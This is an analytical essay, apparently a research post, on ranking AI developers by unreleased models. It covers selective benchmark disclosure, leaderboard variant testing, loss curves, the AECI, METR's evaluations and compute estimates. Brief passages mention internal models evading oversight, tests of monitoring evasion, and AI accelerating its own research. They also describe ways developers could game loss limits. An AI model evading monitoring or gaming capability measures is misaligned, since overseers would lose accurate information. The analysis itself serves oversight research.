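Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a start-up that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded in 2024. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, it has released no models, papers or products, and a launch rumoured for August 2026 never happened. SSI said when it was founded that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people, and that it would sell nothing before then. It would be silent under that plan whether its research was going well or badly, so its silence is weak evidence of either. A simple unravelling argument, which would put SSI at the bottom of the ranking, does not account for this plan.

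That leaves an outsider with only their prior expectations for a company like SSI. One of the nearest comparisons is Thinking Machines Lab, another start-up led by former OpenAI staff. As of October 2026, its best two released models scored 25 and 26 on Artificial Analysis's index, where FutureSearch puts the top five at 54 to 58 and a leading open-weight model at 46. Another is Reflection AI, whose first model FutureSearch describes as far behind. Two companies are a tiny sample, and neither started with SSI's plan. SSI is still most likely well behind the leaders, but this conclusion comes almost entirely from the comparison with similar companies.

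SSI's plan protects it from embarrassment, because a developer that announces in advance that it won't publish doesn't look as if it is hiding a bad result when it stays silent. If several start-ups adopted the same policy, outsiders would lose most of their ability to compare the start-ups' capabilities.

### A leader that skips a benchmark

Silence about a single benchmark is often more informative than publishing no scores, because the developer is publishing other results. Milgrom analysed a similar case, in which a salesman has many facts but the buyer has time for only a few. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one shown.

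Suppose Alder launches a model with a table of nine benchmarks and beats Birch by at least 2 points on each. It leaves out a tenth benchmark, on which Birch advertised a good score last month. On Milgrom's reasoning, a reader should assume that Alder's margin on the tenth is at most 2 points and possibly negative. The reader can use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that Alder lost. If the reader gave Alder an even chance of winning on the tenth benchmark, and thinks Alder would leave out 5% of wins and 60% of losses, the omission raises the probability of a loss to 92%. If Alder often skips benchmarks, leaving out 40% of wins and 70% of losses, the probability is only 64%.

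Developers often leave out a benchmark result for innocent reasons. The benchmark may be saturated, contain faulty questions, or be hard to run. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of long research and programming tasks, need a lot of computing infrastructure and careful choices of method. An omission is most suspicious when the developer reported the same benchmark for its previous model and its rivals still report it.

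If a developer omits a poor benchmark score for a released model, outsiders can run the test themselves within days or weeks, but a poor score for an internal model can stay hidden indefinitely. A developer can also present an unflattering benchmark more favorably instead of omitting it, as OpenAI did when it featured the ARC-AGI-3 score that GPT-6 Astra got with a special adapter.

### Publishing the best of many attempts

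A developer can also mislead with a genuine score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. If it tests 27 equally good variants, their scores will still differ by luck. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest score will be, on average, about two standard errors above the true value (the standard error is the typical size of the luck in one score). The average excess is about 0.6 standard errors for the best of two variants, about 1.5 for the best of 10 and about 2.2 for the best of 50. To correct for this, a reader needs only a rough idea of how many variants there were, since going from 27 to 50 adds just a quarter of a standard error.

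In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied the voting website Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, using data on 2 million contests and 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March 2025. They saw no private models from academic laboratories. Developers could withdraw the variants they didn't want to publish. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller developer with its own models on the site, so they also had a commercial interest in the findings.

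*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much luck affects Chatbot Arena scores by secretly entering the same Cohere model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, or a standard error of about 11. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average, which would make an evenly matched model appear to win 53% of the time.

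Two different versions scored further apart, at 1,059 and 1,097. The 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors of the difference, so part of it was probably real. The effect of luck fades as more people vote, but a real difference remains. A developer that picks the version voters like best therefore ends up with a model that is truly better at pleasing voters, though perhaps no better at anything else.

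LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two identical copies had overlapping error ranges, so their scores did not really disagree. It objected more strongly to a simulation in which private testing added about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. (Singh and colleagues also report the result inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.) LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. With 3,000 votes, the standard error should be about 6 points, so the best score of 50 would be about 14 points too high. LMArena's figure is therefore plausible as the effect of luck alone, but it leaves out the real differences between variants.

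The version of a model ranked on a leaderboard can differ substantially from the one released. An experimental version of Llama 4 reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard, behind only Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled it as experimental, but many users assumed it was the released version. The public version gave shorter answers and lacked the emoji and chatty style that voters had liked.

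The leaderboard later changed its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, a score from anonymous testing stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. A developer that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must make that model public within two weeks. Developers may still test several variants and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on the number of variants, such as three at a time, and for every score to be published permanently. The new rules mostly remove luck from the published scores and prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 swap, but they don't reveal how many variants a developer discarded or how good those were.

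Private testing can leave public traces. On November 14, 2024, a Google model took first place on Chatbot Arena. An OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model took the lead the next day. Companies can't train a new model in a day, so Singh and colleagues argue that a company that responds this quickly must have been testing several variants at once. Google's quick return showed that it had another model ready, though perhaps only a slightly different version of the same one.

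Selecting the best-scoring checkpoint is a bigger problem with internal models because no new votes come in to correct a lucky score. Suppose Alder tests 27 checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 68%, on a benchmark of 200 questions. The standard error is about 3.3 percentage points, so the highest score should be about 75%. Under the ECI formula with a steepness of 0.15, this adds about 2 points to the model's apparent capability, as much as GPT-6 Astra's September lead over Fable 5.1. The real effect would be smaller because similar checkpoints tend to miss the same questions, but it always favours the developer that reports the best of many checkpoints.

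### What the law requires

A legal duty to report changes what can be inferred from a developer's silence, because withholding information can now have legal consequences. Delaney and colleagues described three sets of rules that, as of April 2026, covered the internal use of models to some extent.

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. Developers may redact parts of the framework, and must send the state summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text, and its quarterly summaries are confidential. Neither law sets a minimum safety standard, so a developer has to follow its own plan, however modest. SB 53 also requires developers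 to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies only to companies that sign it, though others must still show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories describe to the European AI Office how they have used a model, including any use to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It is less clear whether the AI Act itself covers a model that a company uses only internally.

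Officials in California, New York and the EU may therefore know much more than the public about internal models. Regular reports reduce Dye's problem for these officials, since a developer has to report on internal use whether or not it wants to advertise a new model. The public mostly sees general frameworks, and two developers with very different internal models could publish nearly identical frameworks. As Delaney and colleagues describe them, none of the three sets of rules requires a developer to publish an internal model's scores.

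Compulsory reports are also a different kind of evidence from voluntary ones. Outsiders should suspect that a developer volunteered a strong result because it was strong. A reporting date fixed by law at least prevents the developer from choosing when to report. But a duty to report findings, without a duty to look for them, can give companies a reason not to look. Charnock and colleagues relay METR's concern that pressure to publish may discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely. In Dye's terms, a company that doesn't run a test can honestly say that it has no result to disclose.

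### Proposals to publish more, and the race objection

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on internal models every 90 days, or sooner if the models' use changes significantly. Their definition of an internally deployed model is broader than usual because it includes released models that the company uses for sensitive work, such as AI research or generating training data. The reports would cover capabilities, use, safety measures and governance.

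The questions about capabilities would help most in ranking developers by their unreleased models. Each developer would explain how its internal models relate to its released ones and where their abilities differ sharply, for instance in cyberattack. It would also report scores on a few benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, and what share of its computing power for running models internally goes to the unreleased ones. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all answered on the same dates, outsiders could compare them without waiting for a proof or a leak.

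The main objection is that such reports could speed up the race between developers. A company that learns its rival has moved a large share of its computing power to internal research may feel it has to do the same. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that developers publish only broad summaries, delay some details, and give sensitive figures to regulators or to outside experts under confidentiality agreements. They consider the remaining risk minimal.

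Publishing only a broad summary of an internal model's capabilities guards against a race between developers, but it leaves the public less able to rank them, because the figures that would alarm a rival are often the ones needed for the ranking. A summary might show that an internal model is much better at cyberattacks than any model on sale, which is useful to a government but gives little indication of whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic.

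The objection also assumes that rivals currently underestimate each other. In the missile gap, secrecy made the race worse, because the United States built more missiles to catch up with a force that didn't exist. If OpenAI is actually one month ahead, an honest report from it would give Anthropic's staff less reason to rush if they had believed the lead was six months, but more reason if they had believed the two were level. Nobody has published good evidence about which mistake is more common among AI developers. Rumours of a rival's success probably spread further than rumours of its failure, which would make overestimates more likely and is a modest argument for publishing.

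Such a report helps rank developers only if readers can believe it. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate what its internal models can do if nobody outside can check. They think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record can embarrass a company later. But Milgrom's salesman tells the truth because the buyer can verify each claim at the time of the sale, whereas a reader of these reports would have to wait for the model's release or rely on someone with access to it.

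## Measurements of unreleased models by developers and outside evaluators

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published measurements of internal models. These are more direct evidence of capability than proofs or a developer's silence, but each developer chose its own measures and applied them to its own models. The results can be used to rank the developers only if the measures have something in common.

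### Model 2 against the Mythos models

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report compared the internal Model 2 with the restricted Mythos 5. Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher on the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. On CoBench v2, a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

The second gap is much larger than the first. Under the ECI formula, with a steepness of 0.15, a model 1.5 points better than Mythos 5 should have scored about 56% on CoBench. The size of Model 2's lead is uncertain. thezvi equates 1.5 AECI points with about a month of progress but guesses that this understates the lead. Anthropic wrote that the improvement was noticeable on many internal tasks but smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which thezvi counts as several releases' worth.

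The two Mythos models change places depending on the test.

| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoBench v2 | 54.8% | 50.3% | 62.8% |
| Order on the AECI | third | second | first |

Luck might explain why Mythos Preview beat Mythos 5 on CoBench. If the test had 200 independent tasks, the typical error in the difference between two scores would be about 5 percentage points, roughly the size of that gap. Model 2's lead of 12.5 points over Mythos 5 would be harder to explain by luck. But if the reversal is real, Anthropic's staff had a model in February that was better at assisting research than the one the company launched in June, and a ranking by AECI would not show this.

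Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because, as Axios quotes the report, its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

### How Anthropic builds the AECI

Anthropic copied Epoch AI's code for the ECI and added its own benchmarks. According to a reference page on Epoch AI, the in-house version, AECI, uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few results connect the two sets of data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. Anthropic changed the wording of its Mythos Preview system card a day after publication to distinguish its version from the public leaderboard, which suggests that readers could confuse the two.

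A weak connection matters because the index estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models that took it. Suppose only three of Alder's models have taken both the public benchmarks and Alder's private ones, and their public scores happen to overstate their ability by 3 points. The index will then rate the private benchmarks as 3 points harder than they are. Every later Alder model tested only on the private benchmarks will look 3 points too strong compared with Birch's models, although the error won't affect comparisons among Alder's own models.

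Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both scales, but Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 score higher on the AECI. Fable 5 scored 162.5 on Epoch's public ECI in September, while 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on figures that Anthropic published on December 4, gives it an AECI of 169.9. Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the ECI and 174.6 on the AECI. Comparing an internal Claude model's AECI with a rival's ECI would therefore credit Anthropic with 7 to 11 points that come from the difference between the scales.

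Anthropic scores both its own models and OpenAI's released models on the AECI. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, against 177.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Neither company has published a more direct comparison, but the conditions favoured Claude. As 机器之心 notes, Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. Most of the benchmarks are also Anthropic's, and a company tends to write tests for the work it trains its models to do. Fable 5.2's 3-point lead is therefore weak evidence that it is the better model. The comparison also leaves out OpenAI's internal model, for which Anthropic has no score.

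### What pretraining loss measures

OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of its internal model but no score like the AECI. A developer can measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins.

At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. The cross-entropy loss is an average over the tokens that actually came next:

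L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here p₁ is the probability the model assigned to the correct first token, p₂ the probability it assigned to the correct second token, and so on for N tokens. The loss is measured in nats because the formula uses the natural logarithm, ln. A model that assigned probability 1 to every correct token would have a loss of 0.

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so log-perplexity equals the loss. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to three correct tokens, its loss is 2.30 / 3, or about 0.77 nats per token. Its perplexity is about 2.15, so its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

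Developers measure a model's loss on held-out text, which they exclude from its training data. Pachocki argues that loss summarises broad ability in one number, is slow to saturate, and can be an early sign of abilities nobody has tested for yet. This makes loss useful for comparing internal models too, since the best of them already score near the maximum on many benchmarks.

### OpenAI's curve

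On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published log-perplexities for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761 and an internal model from November scored 0.732. Lower scores are better, so the internal model predicted OpenAI's code better than any model the company sold.

Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two joined straight lines to data from 13 models. The fit excluded the internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the faster rate, the gap of 0.029 between Astra and the internal model equals about 2.2 months of progress.

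The sevenfold figure depends on how METR fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives a range of four to ten times for the acceleration. If the earlier rate is held at 0.022 a year, that range puts the internal model 1.6 to 4 months ahead of Astra.

OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this unlikely but possible. He also reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer put 5% more text into each token, an equally good model would have a loss per token about 5% higher. GPT-4o's loss is 0.904, so the correction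 would be about 0.04, or nearly two years of progress at the old rate. Progress in the slow years before 2026 may therefore have been faster than it appears.

Even if the kink is real, it may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The later drops could come from larger training runs that the company had put off. gw doesn't claim to know this happened, only that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

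A backlog at OpenAI would fit METR's later observation that OpenAI's curve was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. If OpenAI was clearing a backlog, projecting 0.156 a year into 2027 will place its next internal model too far ahead in a ranking of unreleased models.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, thanked Pachocki for sharing the data but disagreed about how much it shows. Pachocki had proposed that developers agree to stop at certain levels of loss until they could understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan's main objection was that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning.

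OpenAI's own models illustrate this when Anthropic's AECI scores stand next to their losses.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | not known |

Loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the AECI score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the AECI. A ranking by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first, and a limit based on loss would have blocked it but allowed o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's scale, but their AECI scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

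*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain when loss is a good guide to capability. It compared models that had equal losses but differed in size and amount of training data. The models performed about equally well on other tasks, as long as they shared the same body of text, tokenizer and basic design. Rival developers may not share any of these, and they have added a great deal of reinforcement learning since that experiment.

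Three METR researchers also suggested on December 5 that models differ in how well they use a long answer. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but most benchmarks let a model write thousands of tokens before it answers. OpenAI's reasoning models could therefore improve greatly on benchmarks without any change in loss. The reverse may have happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell steeply but neither the ECI nor METR's own index changed slope at the same point. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's index, which is built from tests of public models. The researchers' suggestion is a hypothesis, published in a note that METR says had less review than its reports.

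*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. That seems about right for models from one developer. A very low loss is a good sign that the developer can build a strong model, but a developer with a mediocre loss may still be able to build one.

### Three internal Claude models

Anthropic's charts include three models it has not released, from August, September and November 2026. Kaplan confirms that the one with the lowest loss is the most capable model the company uses internally.

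| Anthropic model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Model 2 is probably not among the three. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so if Model 2's lead of 1.5 points carried over to this version of the AECI, it would score about 171.

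These scores allow a fairly direct estimate of how far Anthropic's internal models are ahead of its released ones. Anthropic had an internal model at 175.8 in August and released Opus 5.5, at 177.4, in September, so its lead at that level was about a month. It had an internal model at 181.8 in September, but its best released model was still at 179.4 on December 4, so its lead at 181.8 was more than two months and still growing. Anthropic's decision to pause general releases until its misuse filters improve will lengthen the lead further.

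The August model also shows how much post-training can affect capability. Its loss was almost the same as Fable 5.2's, so an outsider who knew only the losses would have judged the two models equally capable, but it scored 3.6 AECI points lower. Fable 5.2's better reinforcement learning probably accounts for most of the gap.

### Why nobody can compare the heights of the two curves

Anthropic's best loss is 0.225 and OpenAI's is 0.732. These figures don't show how much better one model predicts text than the other, because the companies use different text and different units.

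A unit problem can reverse a ranking by itself. Suppose Alder reports a loss of 0.80 nats per token and Birch reports 0.75 on the same file. Birch seems to be ahead. But Alder's tokenizer cuts the file into tokens of 4 bytes on average (a byte is about one letter of English), and Birch's tokens average 3.5 bytes. Birch's model has to make more predictions to get through the file, and each one is easier. Dividing by length removes the difference:

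bits per byte = nats per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Alder's model is better because it has fewer bits per byte: 0.80 / (0.693 × 4) = 0.289, compared with 0.75 / (0.693 × 3.5) = 0.309 for Birch's.

Converting both companies' figures to bits per byte would not make them comparable, because some text is easier to predict than other text. Computer code is repetitive, with brackets that must close and names that recur every few lines, and tidy code is easier to predict than messy code. OpenAI's sample comes from its own codebase, and its models might also have an advantage if their training data contained similar code, even with the sample itself excluded.

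Comparing percentage falls in loss doesn't reliably solve this problem, because part of any text is unpredictable, such as an arbitrary name that a programmer has just invented, and no model can push the loss below the floor this creates. OpenAI's loss fell by 19% from GPT-4o to the November internal model. Anthropic's also fell by 19% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month after GPT-4o, to its own November model. If the floor in OpenAI's sample is 0.2, the company has removed 24% of the removable loss since GPT-4o. If the floor is 0.5, it has removed 43%. Nobody has published either company's floor, so the matching percentages may be a coincidence rather than a sign of equal progress in pretraining since mid-2024.

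It is somewhat safer to compare the companies by expressing the gap between each one's best released and best internal models in months of its own progress. OpenAI's gap was 2.2 months, with a range of 1.6 to 4. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.225 in November, or about 0.0036 a month. At that rate, the gap of 0.012 between Fable 5.2 and the November model equals 3.4 months. The AECI gives a similar figure. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads METR's graph of AECI scores as rising by 29 points a year, and at that rate the November model's lead of 6.9 points over Fable 5.2 equals 2.9 months.

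So Anthropic may be holding back about a month more progress than OpenAI. This slightly favours Anthropic, since the two companies' released models are close in capability. But the figure for Anthropic falls within the range estimated for OpenAI, and the OpenAI estimate excludes any gains its internal model has made from reinforcement learning.

A month of progress may not represent the same capability gain at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still growing in late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that each company has sped up once on the public ECI. OpenAI's rate roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic had been slightly faster before these changes, so it is now the faster of the two. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply got its gains from large-scale reinforcement learning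 later. Measured by loss, however, OpenAI shows the sharper acceleration. Which company appears to be improving faster therefore depends on the measure, much as the order of the two Mythos models reverses between CoBench and the AECI.

### What a shared test would need

The developers could fix most of these problems by measuring their models' loss on the same text, in bits per byte. The text must be something neither developer has trained on, which in practice means new or private writing that somebody else keeps secret. It should cover many subjects, since a sample of code would favour a developer that trains mostly on code. Each model should also see the same amount of preceding text, because a name invented by a programmer is easy to predict once the model has seen it.

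The sample has to be large enough for the small differences that matter. Suppose the loss on single tokens typically varies by 1.5 nats around the average, and independently. On a sample of 10,000 tokens the standard error is 0.015, half the gap between Astra and OpenAI's internal model. On a million tokens it is 0.0015. (Testing two models on the same text needs fewer tokens than this, because a token that is hard for one is usually hard for the other.)

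Cheating is harder to prevent. Kaplan worries that a company facing a limit on loss would have reasons to make its loss look worse. 机器之心 lists some ways he thinks a company could do this without hurting the finished product, such as changing how the learning rate (the size of the adjustments in training) falls at the end of a run, or adding a second training objective. Customers don't buy a model for its low loss, so the company would give up almost nothing by raising it. To get a low AECI score, however, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie.

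If people used the same test to rank developers, developers would have an incentive to raise their scores rather than lower them. A company that wanted to impress investors could train on text resembling the test. Basing a ranking and a limit on the same score has the advantage that these incentives partly offset each other, but they can't be relied on to cancel out.

A shared loss test would still rank only the pretrained models, before reinforcement learning. Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a general score for finished models, such as the ECI, along with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and measures of how much AI speeds up research. The general score would help most in ranking developers by their unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI could each run the same private benchmarks on their best internal model, with the same harness and budget for each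 task.

Mowshowitz thinks the published losses don't need to be comparable at first, because the trend within each company matters most. That trend is a reasonable way to judge the speed of progress, but it helps little in ranking developers. He has also called on Google to publish its losses. Without them, loss curves can't show whether Google's internal models are closer to the leaders than its released ones are.

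### What outside evaluators have seen

Outsiders have tested several models before their general release, though mostly models about to launch. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take people at least 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as saying this was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. A much stronger model might therefore have got the same result.

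METR also tested Fable 5.1. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that METR's findings were consistent with its own. Anthropic had found that the model remained well below the company's human researchers and was speeding up research in line with existing trends.

METR had far more access in the autumn, when it assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR interview staff and showed it pretraining and reinforcement learning metrics, the company's use of computing power, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

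*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) The internal scores make it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then continued at its old speed, which would be arguable from the released models alone.

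dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and is more cautious. In two cases, Model 2 and an early version of a Model 3, the internal model shares its date with a released one and scores only 1.6 to 1.7 points more, or about three weeks of progress. dprkay takes them to be different checkpoints from the same pretraining, which is a guess. The data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.6 times the earlier rate. That still counts as an acceleration, just a smaller one than METR's central estimate.

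The public can't fully check METR's conclusion. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing information. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR considered most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

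The same visit showed how a public report can differ from a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just under 2, described as more likely too high than too low, although the company's overall speedup might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was true, but a reader might well have taken it to mean 1.5.

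In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had on July 15 was low. But unlike Anthropic, METR thought these models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and discloses that these companies have given it access to models and let it use them for free. Its findings call for some caution because it relies on the companies' goodwill to see anything internal, but its willingness to criticise Anthropic in public counts in its favour. An evaluator with access to several companies is also the obvious candidate to run a shared test. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who get roughly the access of an employee.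 If the same evaluator were embedded in both companies and could publish only which internal model did better on the same tasks, outsiders would learn more about how the unreleased models rank than from both companies' loss curves.

### The staff survey

When benchmarks can no longer measure a model's capabilities, a developer can survey the people who use it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) did this for Claude Opus 4.6, a released model. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether, with modest improvements to the surrounding tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

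METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious faults in the employee survey. The most pessimistic answer available about the model's ability was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Such a survey would be useless for ranking developers, since Alder's staff and Birch's staff could give identical answers about models of very different strength.

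The form's wording also favored the answer "unlikely". It told employees that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher level of risk in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and afterwards reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. However, one participant had never answered the question directly, and METR expected Anthropic to correct this. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, but it read only summaries of them. It also noted that Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could only shift the results towards lower risk.

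METR was sceptical of such surveys in general because its earlier trials with software developers had shown that people judge poorly how much AI affects their own work. The sample was also small. Even if all 16 employees had clearly said no, as many as one in six of their colleagues might have said yes (the upper end of a 95% range, assuming Anthropic chose the 16 at random). METR recommended surveying more employees, letting them give any percentage, and stating how long each had used the model. It also suggested tracking things that change earlier, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power.

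The terms of that review were stricter than those in the autumn. Anthropic could redact material or veto publication, though it did neither. METR said it wanted to limit companies to redactions in future, and it mentioned only redactions when it described the terms in November.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but largely because of evidence from outside the report. This evidence included METR's own tests and months of public use without any credible account of the model automating a field of research. An internal model has no record of public use, so an evaluator who doubts a company's survey about it must rely mostly on what the company chooses to show.

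## Estimating capability from computing power, staff and money

Outsiders who can't test a company's internal model can still estimate the best model it could have built by looking at its data centres and its spending on computing. These are much harder to hide than a model kept on the company's own servers, because the data centres can use as much power as a city and the computing bill can reach billions of dollars a quarter.

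### From chips to a model

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic a developer does to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Developers often don't report the total, so Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out ways to work it out from other facts. One way is to start from the chips:

training compute = chips held × share given to the run × operations per chip per second × seconds

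Suppose Alder holds 500,000 H100s, common Nvidia chips that can each do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. It uses a fifth of them for a 90-day training run. Chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, so assume they reach 40% of their advertised speed. The run then takes about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The same arithmetic produces a better model if the developer has better methods. Barnett (2025) calls the development of more efficient algorithms algorithmic progress, and treats it as a second route to capability alongside spending more on computing. To compare two developers, an outsider needs both:

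effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Birch's run takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP, half as much as Alder's, but Birch's methods get three times as much out of each operation. Birch's effective compute is therefore 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times Alder's.

Birch's compute advantage is a smaller lead than it sounds. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes how a model's training loss follows a power law in compute, so multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts the loss by about the same proportion. If the exponent is 0.05, Birch's extra compute lowers its loss by about 2%.

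### Who has the computing power

Developers use different chips, so Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts them all to H100-equivalents (H100e). A Google TPUv7 chip does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so it counts as 2.3 H100e. The totals cover research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025.

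| Developer | Computing power used (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

If the errors are independent, these ranges imply a roughly 60% chance that OpenAI had more computing power than Google DeepMind and a roughly 90% chance that it had more than Anthropic.

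The estimates differ in quality. OpenAI has disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses Nvidia's sales figures to convert this capacity into a number of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave a total only 6% lower.

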